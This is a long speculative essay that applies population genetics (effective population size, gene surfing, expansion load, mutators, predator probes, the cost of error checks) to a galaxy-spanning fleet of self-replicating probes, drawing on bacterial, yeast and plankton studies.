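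Krasovec and colleagues estimated the effective population size (Ne) of *Emiliania huxleyi*, an alga whose blooms are visible from space, at about 2.7 million from its mutation rate and genetic diversity. They checked this against codon bias, the tendency to use some DNA spellings of a protein more often than equivalent ones. Selection for the preferred spellings is very weak, so it has a detectable effect only in large populations. This method gave an Ne between 271,000 and 2.7 million. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because they had to take the strength of selection from studies of other organisms.

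A single *Prochlorococcus* population of around 10^13 cells would be about a tenth the size of the example fleet. The plankton data show that a very large census size doesn't guarantee a large Ne, though they don't show that a fleet's ratio of Ne to census size would be similarly low.

### Whether Ne would level off in a fleet

In *The Population-Genetic Environment*, Lynch argues that in populations as large as those of single-celled organisms, effective population size (Ne) only about doubles when the census size (N) increases tenfold. The chapter describes this growth as logarithmic, but doubling with every tenfold increase is a power law, with Ne rising roughly as N^0.3.

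As a rough test, the chapter starts from species with an Ne of 10^4 and a census of 10^6, and projects upwards to an average bacterial species with a census of 10^21. Doubling Ne for each of the fifteen tenfold increases in census would give about 3 × 10^8. The chapter's calculation multiplies by e (about 2.7) at each step instead of 2, and gives about 10^10. Biologists' largest estimates of Ne, near 10^9, lie between the two.

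The same rule would give the example fleet an Ne of about 2.6 million with doublings, or 30 million with the larger multiplier. With antimutators that remove a tenth of errors, the barrier would be between about 3 × 10^-7 and 4 × 10^-6. With doublings, a thousand times as many probes would lower the barrier only eightfold.

But the rule depends on interference among linked mutations, and probes with a single parent would be fully exposed to it. Ne can be low even with some recombination, as in *Prochlorococcus*, where recombination introduces about 1.7 times as many single-letter differences as mutation does.

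Harmful mutations would reduce Ne by a negligible amount in a fleet with almost no mutations. Charlesworth and colleagues show that, without recombination, strongly harmful mutations reduce Ne to the share of the population that carries none of them. If U is 10^-12 and each error reduces a unit's offspring by 1%, about 100 harmful errors would arise in each generation across a fleet of 10^14 units, and each would last for about 100 generations. Only around 10,000 units would carry one at any time.

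Helpful errors could cause more trouble, because a single one can affect the whole fleet. Suppose one helpful error arises for every thousand harmful ones and lets its line replicate 1% faster. With U at 10^-12, the fleet would produce one every ten generations, and about 2% of them would escape early loss by chance, so a successful variant would emerge about once every 500 generations. Each would descend from one probe, so its spread would eliminate other variants much as a crash to a single survivor would. If such variants could spread throughout the fleet, they would limit Ne to the thousands, however large the fleet. With U at 10^-20, they would emerge once in 50 billion generations, far longer than any fleet could plausibly last.

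So Lynch's rule would not apply to a fleet that copied well enough, but with 10^14 units, even a low error rate per copying may not be low enough. If newcomers to a settled system could easily displace the local units, selection for accuracy could act across the fleet, but a fast-replicating variant with a poor copier could also spread across it. If systems kept newcomers out, no variant could sweep through the fleet, and selection would act on only about 1,000 units in each system.

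## Drift at the edge of an expanding fleet

While a fleet is still spreading, the few probes at its front are the ancestors of nearly all the probes in territory settled later. A variant can therefore become common just by being at the front. Biologists call this gene surfing, because the variant rides forward on the wave of settlement.

Suppose the front consists of 1,000 newly settled systems at some early point. If all later settlement starts from them, each will on average lead to the settlement of about 10^8 of the example fleet's 10^11 systems. A copying error in one of those 1,000 systems could therefore reach about 10^8 systems without helping the probes that carry it, whereas the same error in a system far behind the front might never spread beyond that system.

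In *Gene surfing in expanding populations*, Hallatschek and Nelson count surfing as successful once every pioneer at the front descends from the same individual. An individual is more likely to become that ancestor the closer it is to the edge, but more attempts start further back because there are more individuals there.

### Sectors in bacterial colonies

In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008) demonstrated surfing with two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. They put a droplet of about a million mixed cells on hard agar and photographed the colony for four days. The colours stayed finely mixed where the droplet had landed. Further out they separated into single-coloured patches, most of which soon lost contact with the edge, leaving a few wide sectors. Both strains grew equally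 fast, so chance alone determined which colour filled each sector.

Drift would be weak among a million cells in a well-shaken flask. On the plate, only the cells in a band about 70 micrometres wide could leave descendants on new ground, and the pattern behind that band no longer changed. In another colony, cells of one colour made up 5% of the starting mixture, yet two patches of them grew into sectors that reached the edge.

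A sector ends when its two boundaries, which wander sideways at random, run into each other. As a round colony grows, its lengthening edge carries the boundaries apart until they stop colliding. The number of sectors that survive depends only weakly on the width of the starting area. By the researchers' scaling argument, a starting area ten times as wide would leave about twice as many sectors. Yeast colonies also formed sectors, but their boundaries were straighter and many more sectors survived.

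A fleet launched with a single design would start with no variants to sort. Its sectors would come from copying errors made on the way, and each would cover the region settled by descendants of the probe in which the error arose. The galaxy's disc is flat on a large scale, like a bacterial colony on a plate, but the fleet would spread in all three dimensions for the first few hundred light years. García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024) studied three-dimensional spread in *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers* by growing two-coloured *E. coli* inside a gel, and note that such experiments are still sparse.

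### Pulled and pushed waves

The strength of drift at a front depends on where growth happens. If individuals reproduce fastest when alone, those at the very tip lead the expansion, which physicists call a pulled wave. If they reproduce faster near neighbours, for instance because they feed or defend themselves together, the crowd behind the tip can drive the expansion, which is then called a pushed wave.

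Birzu, Hallatschek and Korolev (2017), in *Neither pulled nor pushed*, simulated pulled and pushed waves in a row of patches that each held up to N individuals. They started with two equally fit variants and measured how quickly the front lost diversity, which gives the front's effective population size, Ne. In a pulled wave, Ne grows only as the cube of the logarithm of N, because there is always about one individual at the leading edge, however crowded the patches behind it are. In a fully pushed wave, Ne grows in direct proportion to N.

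Between these they found a third class, which they named semi-pushed. Most of the growth there happens behind the tip, but rare excursions of the tip still cause a lot of drift. Ne grows as N^a, where:

a = 2q/(1 − q), with q = √(1 − (v_F/v)^2)

Here v is the speed of the front, and v_F, the Fisher speed, is how fast the front would move if only the growth of isolated individuals mattered. The Fisher speed is 2√(Dr), where D is the dispersal rate of individuals and r is their growth rate when isolated.

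The formulas leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing how Ne grows than for predicting its value. The table shows the effect of raising each patch's capacity from a thousand individuals to a billion.

| Type of wave | Speed of front compared with Fisher speed | Increase in the front's Ne when N rises from 10^3 to 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled | equal | 27 times |
| Semi-pushed | 1% faster | about 90 times |
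| Semi-pushed | 3% faster | about 6,000 times |
| Fully pushed | at least 6% faster | 1,000,000 times |

Expansions that differ only slightly in speed can therefore differ enormously in drift. The logarithmic rule is exact only for very large N. Over the range that Birzu and colleagues could simulate, Ne in pulled waves rose roughly as the cube root of N, which would give a 100-fold increase instead of a 27-fold one.

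### Which kind of wave a fleet would be

Birzu and colleagues mostly used a growth rate that depends on how full a patch is:

r(n) = r0 × (1 − n/N) × (1 + B × n/N)

In this equation, n is the number of individuals present, r0 is the growth rate of a lone individual, and B measures how much neighbours help. The wave is pulled when B is 2 or less and fully pushed when B is at least 4. When B is 4, growth per individual is fastest in a patch that is three-eighths full, at about 56% above the rate for a lone individual.

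Probes could plausibly meet that condition. A lone founder must mine, refine metal and make computer chips with whatever it brought, while a hundred units could divide the work between specialised factories. Settlement could well be a fully pushed wave, judging by local growth alone.

However, the model also assumes that neighbouring patches keep exchanging individuals while they fill up. In the example fleet, one probe founds each system and its descendants take all the space. Probes behind the front may replicate quickly, but their variants reach the new system too late to matter. For a founder whose descendants double ten times before launching the next founder, the harmonic mean gave an Ne of about 5. If they doubled thirty times, to about a billion units, Ne would still be only about 15. Large local populations therefore raise Ne even less in a chain of single founders than in a pulled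 wave.

Later arrivals could change this if they landed soon enough after the first. If the number of units in a new system doubles every 500 years and another probe arrives every 1,000 years, the first probe's descendants will still make up about 75% of the units when the system is full. If a probe arrives every 100 years instead, their share falls to about 13%, and the system will be about as diverse as if 14 probes had founded it together. This assumes that the first arrival doesn't keep the others away from the asteroids.

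*Genetic drift in range expansions is very sensitive to density feedback* (Birzu, Matin and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in theory. Drift falls dramatically when individuals in crowded places disperse more, because many more migrants from those diverse regions reach the edge. As this tendency gets stronger, the front's Ne goes from growing with the logarithm of local population size to growing in direct proportion to it. Engineers could produce the same tendency by letting only full systems launch probes, but they would also have to send many probes to each target.

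### Long-distance launches

Launches that skip over many stars would break up the front. In a common model of these launches, the probability that a jump covers at least x times the shortest distance is x^(−μ), so a smaller μ means more long jumps. On a flat surface, this model has three possible outcomes.

| Value of μ | Share of jumps that go at least ten times the shortest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
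| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | A steady front with sectors |
| 2.5 | 1 in 320 | Large single-variant patches, with diversity steadily lost |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | A fine speckle of small patches, with much of the diversity kept |

In the middle case, a distant outpost has time to fill a large region before the main population arrives, so a single lucky jump can determine what lives there. In the last case, there are so many outposts that no single one has much effect. Occasional long launches could therefore make chance more important in a fleet, while frequent ones would make it less important.

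These models treat jumps as instantaneous, but a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need 10,000 years to cover 1,000 light years. It would still arrive long before the main front. If each 10-light-year hop took 100 years of flight and 5,000 years of building, the front would need about 510,000 years to cover the same distance.

Long launches also reduce the number of copyings, from at least 100 for the chain of short hops to one for the direct flight. Launching from old systems well behind the front helps further, because selection has had more time to remove bad variants there.

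### The build-up of harmful errors

Harmful variants can also surf. In *On the accumulation of deleterious mutations during range expansions*, Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues (2013) simulated a population spreading along a line of sites, where 90% of the mutations that affected fitness were harmful. Fitness rose in the old core of the range and fell steadily at the front. The number of harmful mutations per site increased almost linearly with distance from the origin. Peischl and colleagues call the harm from mutations that arose at the front "expansion load".

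They approximate the weaker selection at the front by replacing a mutation's true effect, s, with a smaller one:

s_e = s × m × ln(2/m)/(2r)

If 10% of individuals migrate each generation and the growth rate is 0.7, selection at the front is only about a fifth as strong as elsewhere. At a site with room for 1,000 individuals, a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1% would be about 7% as likely as a neutral mutation to take over in a settled population, but about 63% as likely at the front.

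More migration weakens the effect, and faster growth strengthens it. Peischl and colleagues expect expansion load where sites hold several hundred to thousands of individuals and mutations reduce fitness by up to a few percent. The example fleet, with a single founder and 1,000 units in each system, falls within that population range. The simulated organisms had two copies of each gene and reproduced sexually, so the exact numbers would not carry over to probes.

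In two dimensions, harmful mutations accumulated at the same average rate as along a line, but different mutations built up in different parts of the front, and a single mutation rarely spread across all of it. Populations also recovered faster once the expansion stopped, though the mutation load could still last for thousands of generations.

Indirect evidence from human genomes fits the theory. Peischl and colleagues compared 17 Africans with 25 people whose ancestors had spread out of Africa. Prediction software classed 27% of the variants found only in the non-Africans as harmful, compared with 21% of those found only in the Africans.

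*E. coli* provides a more direct test. Bosshard, Dupanloup and colleagues (2017), in *Accumulation of Deleterious Mutations During Bacterial Range Expansions*, let bacteria with a high mutation rate spread over agar plates for about 1,650 generations. The bacteria's ability to grow fell significantly. Bacteria with the same mutation rate gained fitness in a well-mixed environment, so the decline came from spreading across space and not from the mutation rate alone.

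Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues (2020), in *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions*, followed 12 of these lines in more detail and analysed 10 after excluding two for contamination. The strain was K12 MG1655 with the gene *mutS* switched off, which disables one of the cell's main systems for repairing copying errors. Every three days for 39 days, the researchers took about a million cells from a random point on each colony's edge and started a new plate with them. The lines gained an average of 3.1 mutations per day, or about 120 in total. The colonies' radius after three days of growth fell by an average of 95 micrometres per day of the experiment.

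The decline was statistically significant only between days 12 and 21, apparently because helpful mutations had offset the harmful ones before then. The 2017 paper estimated that a new mutation reduced fitness by 0.38% on average. If each of the 120 mutations had that effect and the effects multiplied, fitness would fall by about 37%.

A founding probe is a much tighter bottleneck than a million cells, so a fleet with the same error rate should deteriorate faster. But the deterioration depends heavily on that rate. In the 2017 experiment, lines with a lower mutation rate gained only a quarter to a third as many mutations, and their fitness didn't measurably change.

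*Serial founder effects slow range expansion in an invasive social insect* found that as Asian honeybees spread through Australia, colonies at the edge of the range produced fewer offspring, which slowed the invasion. Much of this harm came from bees inheriting two matching copies of a sex-determining gene, a problem that a probe with one parent could not have.

### Expansions that speed up

Expanding populations can also get better at expanding. In *Mutational and Selective Processes Involved in Evolution during Bacterial Range Expansions* (2019), Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues selected 20 lines of high-mutation *E. coli* for fast expansion and let 20 others spread freely. All 20 selected lines formed larger colonies than their ancestors, while the others did not. The selected lines improved because enough helpful mutations had arisen to outweigh the harmful ones. Selection had not worked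 by removing harmful mutations, since the two groups had similar numbers of mutations.

Speed can evolve without anyone selecting for it, because the individuals that travel furthest end up together at the front and reproduce there. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* tested this by comparing ordinary laboratory invasions with ones in which shuffling individuals prevented this sorting. The sorted populations evolved greater dispersal and spread faster, but evolution increased the variation between invasions far more than their average speed.

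In a fleet, a variant that launched its daughters sooner would tend to reach new systems first, even if it was worse at everything else. If it completed each hop 1% faster than its neighbours, it would be about 50 hops ahead after 5,000. The front could therefore select strongly for speed but only weakly for reliability, so it could advance quickly even if its probes were in poor condition.

### If no variant can take over

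The usual definition of Ne compares a real population with an ideal one in which every variant eventually takes over or disappears. A fleet that settles each star only once would not behave like that. In a model of circular colonies, *Life at the front of an expanding population* (2008) finds that a finite number of sectors survives, because the growing perimeter counteracts drift. No variant would then take over the whole fleet, however long the fleet kept spreading.

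*Geometry-induced competitive release in a meta-population model of range expansions* (Gonzalez Nuñez and Beller, 2025) uses rules that closely match this kind of settlement. The first arrival at each site decides its type, growth happens only at the front, and sites behind the front never change. A harmful mutant spreads more slowly than its neighbours, so they usually surround it and cut it off from the front. Selection then stops the mutant from spreading further but does not remove it from the sites it already holds, so it survives as an enclosed bubble.

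Resource-rich patches help slower-spreading mutants, even though they speed up both types equally. If a mutant enters a rich patch first, it emerges from the far side ahead of its neighbours, which then take a long time to close in. For a very rich patch of radius R and a mutant that spreads more slowly by a fraction s, the paper's equation gives an average bubble length of 2R(2 − s)/s. With a patch 100 light years in radius, a line that spread 10% more slowly would last for about 3,800 light years. One that spread 1% more slowly would last for about 40,000, most of the distance from the galactic centre to the rim. The galaxy may therefore be too small for competition at the front to eliminate mildly harmful variants.

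A single Ne for the whole fleet is of little use in these conditions. Because the surviving sectors never merge, it would tend towards infinity, as in Wright's island model without migration, and would not reflect the strength of selection. Ne is still meaningful within one system or along a short stretch of the front. It would become meaningful for the whole fleet again if systems died out and neighbours resettled them, as in the recolonisation models.

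For a fleet that only expands, a better measure is the number of copyings, g, between the original launch and the probes now at a given star. If each copying adds an average of U harmful errors and selection removes none on the way, those probes will carry an average of U × g harmful errors, and the chance that they carry none is e^(−Ug), regardless of the size of the rest of the fleet.

| Path | Copyings | Expected harmful errors if U is 10^-3 | If U is 10^-6 | If U is 10^-12 |
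|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the rim in 50 long hops, with ten copyings per stop | 500 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 5 × 10^-10 |
| To the rim in 5,000 short hops, with one copying per stop | 5,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 5 × 10^-9 |
| To the rim in 5,000 short hops, with ten copyings per stop | 50,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| The same, followed by a billion years of replacing worn-out units | about 1 million | about 1,000 | about 1 | about 10^-6 |

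The first three rows are realistic for mild errors, because selection has little effect on them when Ne is about 5. In the last row, selection within the system would have time to remove some of these errors. After about 50 million years, replacing worn-out units would have added as many copying events as the longest journey in the table.

Errors would be spread unevenly, because probes at neighbouring stars share most of their ancestry and therefore most of their errors. With a U of 10^-6 and 5,000 copyings, about one rim star in 200 would on average have probes with a harmful error, but those stars would lie in clusters, each settled by the descendants of one faulty probe. One fleet might have hardly any such stars, while another might have an early error across a tenth of the galaxy.

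The error rate can also change along the way, and the expected number of errors is then the sum of the rates at each copying. Suppose U starts at 10^-6 and a mutator raises it to 10^-3 after the first 1,000 copyings on a path of 50,000. The remaining 49,000 would add about 49 harmful errors, and the probes at every star settled from that line would inherit the faulty copier. Selection would have little chance to remove the mutator during the expansion, because only about ten copyings separate a founder's arrival from the next launch, while a mutator's disadvantage can take hundreds or thousands of copyings to build up.

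## Whether selection favours accurate copying among distant lineages

In most models of mutation rates, selection works because lineages compete for limited space. Most lineages in a galactic fleet would not compete with each other. A faulty lineage on one side of the galaxy takes no asteroids from a lineage that copies more accurately on the other side, so the second lineage's accuracy does nothing to remove the first.

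### Failure and competition

A faulty line can disappear because it fails on its own or because a better line replaces it. Failure on its own can happen in any star system, since it doesn't require a competing line, but it removes only lines that copy very badly.

Suppose a healthy settlement founds two more on average, each through a single copying. An error that cuts the average to 1.9 barely slows the lineage's growth. The lineage dies out only if the average drops below one. If U is the average number of harmful errors per copying and every such error is fatal, a fraction e^(−U) of copies survives, so the lineage keeps growing if 2e^(−U) exceeds 1, or U is below about 0.69. By comparison, selection inside one isolated system of 1,000 units stalls at a U of around 10^-2.

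Mild errors kill a line slowly. If each one reduces the number of new settlements by 1%, about 69 of them lower the average from two to one. A line with a U of 10^-3 needs about 69,000 copyings to collect that many, but it reaches the galaxy's rim in 50,000 even with ten copyings per stop, so it could cross the galaxy before it fails.

If neighbours resettle a system after its line fails, an accurate line can replace an inaccurate one without meeting it. This competition would be slow, because at a thousand years per copying, the line in this example would take 69 million years to fail. The nearest neighbours would also often have the same faulty copier, since they tend to descend from the same founder.

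### Why small advantages stop compounding

Competition can remove much smaller faults, because small differences compound when lines grow exponentially or keep replacing each other in a full system. If one unit among 1,000 starts a line that leaves 1% more copies per generation, and the line survives the first generations, when it could easily die out by chance, it will outnumber all the others combined by about 21 to 1 after 1,000 generations.

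A spreading fleet cannot grow exponentially for long. One probe becomes the example fleet's 10^14 units in only 47 doublings, and well before then the speed of the fleet's front limits its growth. In a flat galaxy, a lineage whose front moves 1% faster gets 1% further and settles about 2% more systems, however long the expansion lasts.

| Copying generations | Size of the better line relative to the other, if both grow exponentially | Systems settled relative to the other, if each grows only at its front |
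|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1.6 times | 1.02 times |
| 1,000 | 21,000 times | 1.02 times |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10^21 times | 1.02 times |

The last column assumes that the two lines spread into separate regions. Where their fronts meet, the faster line also gradually cuts off the slower one, but at first this affects only the boundary.

Carl Shulman made a related argument in 2012 about two civilisations that start spreading at the same time. One wants only to expand as fast as possible, while the other also wants to fill its systems with happy lives, so its probes have to carry extra instructions. Shulman suggested that the instructions might add a billionth to the stored data and, since data make up little of a probe's mass, slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the slower probes would fall 0.01 light years behind, which would matter far less than meteorite strikes and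 the uneven spacing of stars.

In unlimited space, even this penalty would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would get ahead of the slower ones and enclose them. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman puts the limit at a few billion light years, so selection between waves of settlers can act only over a limited distance.

Shulman's reasoning about probes' goals also applies to any small burden, including checks on copying. A check that slowed a line by a trillionth would leave it about 470,000 kilometres behind after 50,000 light years, a little more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. A check that slowed it by 0.1% would leave it 50 light years behind, or five hops. The slower line might lose some systems along its boundary with a faster one, but it would keep the territory behind its own front.

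This protects careful and careless lines from each other. If better copying lets a line spread 0.1% faster, that line also gains only five hops across half the galaxy.

### Mutants that prey on other probes

Lineages would affect each other much more if some could take over systems that others had settled. The most studied example is a mutant that dismantles other probes for parts. Chyba and Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators would hold back a fleet's expansion.

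Wiley replies that predators would rarely catch their prey. They could attack only inside star systems, since a probe travelling between stars at a tenth of the speed of light is practically out of reach. They would also have to stop and replicate, as their prey do. Predators could still block expansion beyond the place where they arose, leaving what Wiley calls a "predator shadow", a region the original probes never reach. If predators arose independently on every side, they could enclose the fleet, but Wiley thinks such mutations would be too rare.

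Whether distant lines stay isolated depends on how fast the most aggressive mutant can travel through settled space. According to Wiley, predators that arise east of the homeworld can never catch the westward front before it reaches the edge of the galaxy. This is true if they spread no faster than the original probes. But if they spread twice as fast and first appear at the eastern front when the fleet has expanded 1,000 light years in every direction, they will catch the western front after it has moved another 2,000 light years, long before it reaches the edge.

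Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated predator and prey probes on a network of 500 stars. The simulation used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to model populations of animals such as foxes and rabbits. Prey replicate until they reach a star's capacity, predators multiply by consuming prey, and some of each move to neighbouring stars.

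In the basic case, each star can support 20,000 prey. If travel between stars is ignored, Forgan's values give a balance of about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. The predators greatly reduce the prey but do not eliminate them, because predators would starve without prey. When Forgan made travel a million times rarer, the populations took longer to settle, but the final totals hardly changed. Settling took 200 to 400 million years, and each star's early history depended heavily on its neighbours.

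The equations treat population sizes as continuous, so a population can recover from a small fraction of a probe. In a real fleet with little traffic, the prey or the predators in a system could die out.

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* changes one assumption and gets a different result. It points out that a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids, so it would not depend on prey as a fox does. With x original probes and y mutants, its equations are:

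dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the originals' growth rate, β is the rate at which mutants destroy them, and B is the rate at which originals turn into mutants. Mutants gain δ from each encounter, die at rate γ and grow at rate A on raw materials. Forgan's model lacks the A term. If A is larger than γ, the mutants multiply even without prey. Eventually there are enough mutants that βy exceeds α − B, and the originals then decline to extinction. This happens even if B is zero and the mutation occurs only once.

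The paper predicts that new predators will repeatedly replace old ones. But its equations leave out distance, so every mutant can reach every original from the start. Across a galaxy, new predators would have to spread from one star system to the next, and they would stop wherever residents could keep them out.

Contact of this kind would not necessarily favour accurate copying. A predator wins because it can eat its rivals, and its descendants inherit whatever copier it had. If anything, a lineage that makes more errors has more chances to produce a predator.

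### How mutators spread with helpful errors

In the long run, a mutator lowers its line's fitness by ΔU per copying, where ΔU is the number of extra harmful errors it causes, but it also produces more of the rare helpful errors. In an asexual line, the mutator is inherited together with any helpful error, so if that error takes over, the mutator takes over with it (biologists call this hitchhiking).

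Raynes, Wylie and colleagues (2018), in *Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size*, worked out when hitchhiking outweighs the cost. A mutator can take over by chance, despite its extra harmful errors, or by producing a helpful error that spreads. The second route has a probability of about (U_ben/U_del) × P, where U_ben and U_del are the rates of helpful and harmful errors and P is the chance that a helpful error takes over once it has arisen. This probability hardly depends on the size of the population, N. A variant with no effect takes over with probability 1/N, which falls as N grows. Mutators therefore do better than neutral variants when N is above roughly:

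N_crit = U_del/(U_ben × P)

In the paper's main example, harmful mutations are 100 times as common as helpful ones, and a helpful one gives a 10% advantage, so P is about 18% and the critical population size is about 550. Selection works against mutators in smaller populations, except those so small that drift masks the mutators' disadvantage as well.

Raynes and colleagues tested this with yeast. They disabled a repair gene to make a strain that mutated about 20 times as fast as normal, mixed it in equal parts with ordinary yeast and grew hundreds of cultures for roughly 225 to 250 generations. At each transfer to fresh medium, they carried over a fixed number of cells.

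| Cells let through at each transfer | Cultures | Mutators took over | Mutators died out | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 276 | 162 | 25 | 89 |
| About 80 | 275 | 112 | 124 | 39 |
| About 20 | 273 | 53 | 208 | 12 |

In the large populations, the winning mutators grew better than their ancestors, as expected if helpful mutations had caused them to win. In the small populations, ordinary yeast usually won just by outlasting mutators that had accumulated harmful mutations.

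The drift-barrier argument leaves out helpful mutations almost entirely, so it implies that larger populations should always copy more accurately. But a large population can favour worse copying if mutators, the lineages that copy less accurately, spread by hitchhiking on the helpful mutations they produce. If harmful errors in a fleet were 1,000 times as common as helpful ones, and a helpful one gave a 1% advantage, this could happen above a critical size of about 50,000 units. An isolated system of 1,000 units is well below that size, while a fleet of 10^14 freely competing units is far above it. Isolation weakens selection for accuracy, but it would also keep mutators from hitchhiking across the fleet.

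A fleet whose systems exchanged a few probes might lose some of the protection that small populations provide. Raynes, Sniegowski and Weinreich (2019), in *Migration promotes mutator alleles in subdivided populations*, used simulations and yeast to study groups each too small to favour mutators. Mutators could still succeed in the population as a whole when enough individuals moved between the groups. Division into groups could even help mutators when migration was rare.

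A mutator could hitchhike even while rare. Earlier experiments with *E. coli* had suggested otherwise, because mutators won when they started above a certain frequency and lost when they started below it. Raynes and Weinreich (2019), in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, traced this pattern to the small number of cultures in each experiment. In their simulations of 10 million individuals, a single mutator had a 0.056% chance of taking over. That was 5,600 times the chance of a neutral variant, but still so low that an experimenter with a few cultures would almost always see the mutator vanish.

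This reasoning holds only if errors are fairly frequent, because the formula for N_crit assumes that a mutator's line makes at least one error before it dies out by chance. If a mutator raised U to 10^-9 in a system of 1,000 units, even a line that filled the system for 1,000 generations would make only a million copies, with about a one in a thousand chance of a single harmful error. The mutator's fate would then depend on drift, because neither harmful nor helpful errors would have time to affect it.

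A worsening environment can also favour mutators. Tuffaha and Wahl (2025), in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, modelled an asexual population that will die out in such an environment unless a suitable mutation saves it. If the saving mutation arises in a mutator, the survivors are all mutators. When the original mutation rate is low, this is likely only if the environment changes very slowly, because a mutator must first arise and then acquire the saving mutation. Any mutators already present have a considerable advantage over accurate copiers in that case. A fleet running out of good ore would therefore be at greater risk from existing mutators that selection had failed to remove than from new ones.

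### Mutation rates at the edge of a range

A population at an expanding front keeps encountering new conditions, so helpful errors may be more valuable there. Cobben, Mitesser and Kubisch (2017), in *Evolving mutation rate advances the invasion speed of a sexual species*, simulated a species spreading through a landscape whose temperature changed steadily from one end to the other. The landscape was 250 patches long and 20 wide, and each patch could hold about 100 individuals. Each individual's genes controlled its chance of moving to a neighbouring patch, the temperature that suited it and how often all its genes mutated.

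Cobben and colleagues kept the species in its home area for 10,000 generations before letting it spread, and it then filled the landscape in 1,000 to 1,500 generations. Mutation rates rose at the front because the first individuals to survive in each new temperature zone tended to have recently changed genes. After the expansion, new mutations mostly made individuals less suited to where they lived, and the rates fell again.

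Weak selection at the front was only part of the reason for the higher rates. When Cobben and colleagues fixed the mutation rate at a low level, the species spread more slowly. Making 90% of mutations lethal, instead of 10%, reduced the peak mutation rate about tenfold, but the rate still rose during the expansion.

*Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species* reaches the opposite conclusion for sexual populations, even when their environment changes rapidly. Sex separates mutators from the helpful mutations they cause, which makes it harder for mutators to spread by hitchhiking with those mutations. Probes would be asexual, so this finding gives little reason to expect their copying error to stay low.

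The temperature gradient is a better reason for doubt. Every step of the simulated expansion required new genes, and most nonlethal mutations did little harm. A fleet would face similar pressure only if unchanged probes often failed at new kinds of star system. A general-purpose factory that adjusted its methods to local ore without changing its description would gain little from copying errors.

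The bacterial expansions described earlier do not answer this question either. In their 2020 experiment, Bosshard and colleagues disabled the same repair gene in every line, so accurate and inaccurate copiers never competed at the front.

### What accuracy costs

Selection can favour less accurate copying even if no error is ever helpful, because checking takes time and energy, and a line that checks less can replicate sooner. Biologists call this time and energy the cost of fidelity. It immediately affects the individual that does the checking, while the harm from a mutator's errors builds up gradually.

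*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (Liu and Zhang, 2021) provides strong evidence that something besides drift keeps mutation rates up. Liu and Zhang reasoned that random changes to yeast's genes would nearly always raise the mutation rate if selection had already pushed it down to the drift barrier, but would often lower it if selection was holding it above the barrier.

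Liu and Zhang disabled a repair gene in yeast to speed up mutation and kept 96 mutation-accumulation lines for about 1,500 generations. The 93 surviving lines gained an average of 879 mutations each. They then put the repair gene back and were able to measure the mutation rates of 44 lines. The rate was significantly higher than in the original yeast in 19 lines and significantly lower in 13. In ten of those 13, it had fallen by at least half.

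Large improvements in accuracy are therefore readily available to yeast, but natural selection has not kept them. At least in yeast, this weakens the explanation that mutation rates are far above 1/Ne because each antimutator improves accuracy only slightly. Liu and Zhang put the drift barrier for yeast at about 5 × 10^-7 mutations per functional genome per generation. The actual rate is about 1.7 × 10^-3, over 3,000 times higher. Mutation rates also differ among natural strains at least 540 times less than they would if they had drifted freely.

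Liu and Zhang consider their results a refutation of the drift-barrier hypothesis. The reason the mutation rate stays raised is less certain. They found that removing the gene *PSP2* cut mutations by 42%, and yeast without it grew more slowly in some conditions but faster in others. Other researchers found a trade-off between fast and accurate copying in viruses. But Liu and Zhang's lines with lower mutation rates did not grow significantly more slowly. They think the rate more likely stays raised because accurate copying directly reduces fitness, and that hitchhiking may push it higher from time to time, but their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

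### A check that takes 0.1% of the time

A probe that skips an error check copies itself faster but makes more errors. Suppose the check takes 0.1% of the time it takes to build a copy. Where replication speed decides which lines grow, skipping the check gives an advantage of roughly 0.001 per copying, or nearer 0.0007 if each line doubles at every copying. The long-run disadvantage is ΔU, the number of harmful errors per copying that the check would have prevented. Selection favours the check only if ΔU is more than about 0.001.

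| U with the check | U without it | Cost of skipping (ΔU) | Gain from skipping | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | Skipping, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 10^-6 | 10^-4 | about 10^-4 | 10^-3 | Skipping, by a factor of 10 |
| 10^-6 | 10^-3 | about 10^-3 | 10^-3 | Neither |
| 10^-4 | 10^-2 | about 10^-2 | 10^-3 | The check, by a factor of 10 |

In the first row, selection favours a probe that copies a million times less accurately, because errors are so rare either way that preventing them is worth less than the time it takes.

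Selection favours the careless variant more effectively in a larger population. With an Ne of 1,000, an advantage of 0.001 makes the variant only about 2.3 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. With an Ne of 10^9, the same advantage makes it about two million times as likely. On the drift-barrier argument alone, a population that large could hold U near 10^-8, but if checks reduce fitness, selection may instead remove them very efficiently.

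Timing also favours a variant that skips the check, because its extra errors build up slowly. Even in the last row of the table, where the check is worth keeping, the variant grows faster than its neighbours for about its first ten copyings if each error reduces offspring by 1%. In the example fleet, roughly ten copyings take place between a founder's arrival and the next launch, so the variant could reach another star before its disadvantage showed.

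The 0.1% is an assumption, and some checks would take much less time. A computer that read a gigabyte per second would need about 35 hours to calculate the hash of the example fleet's whole description. If building a probe took 500 years, as in Kowald's model, the check would take eight millionths of the build time, and selection would favour it if it prevented more than about one harmful error in 100,000 copyings. Physical inspections would probably take longer, especially if a factory had to run every new bearing for a month to see how it wore.

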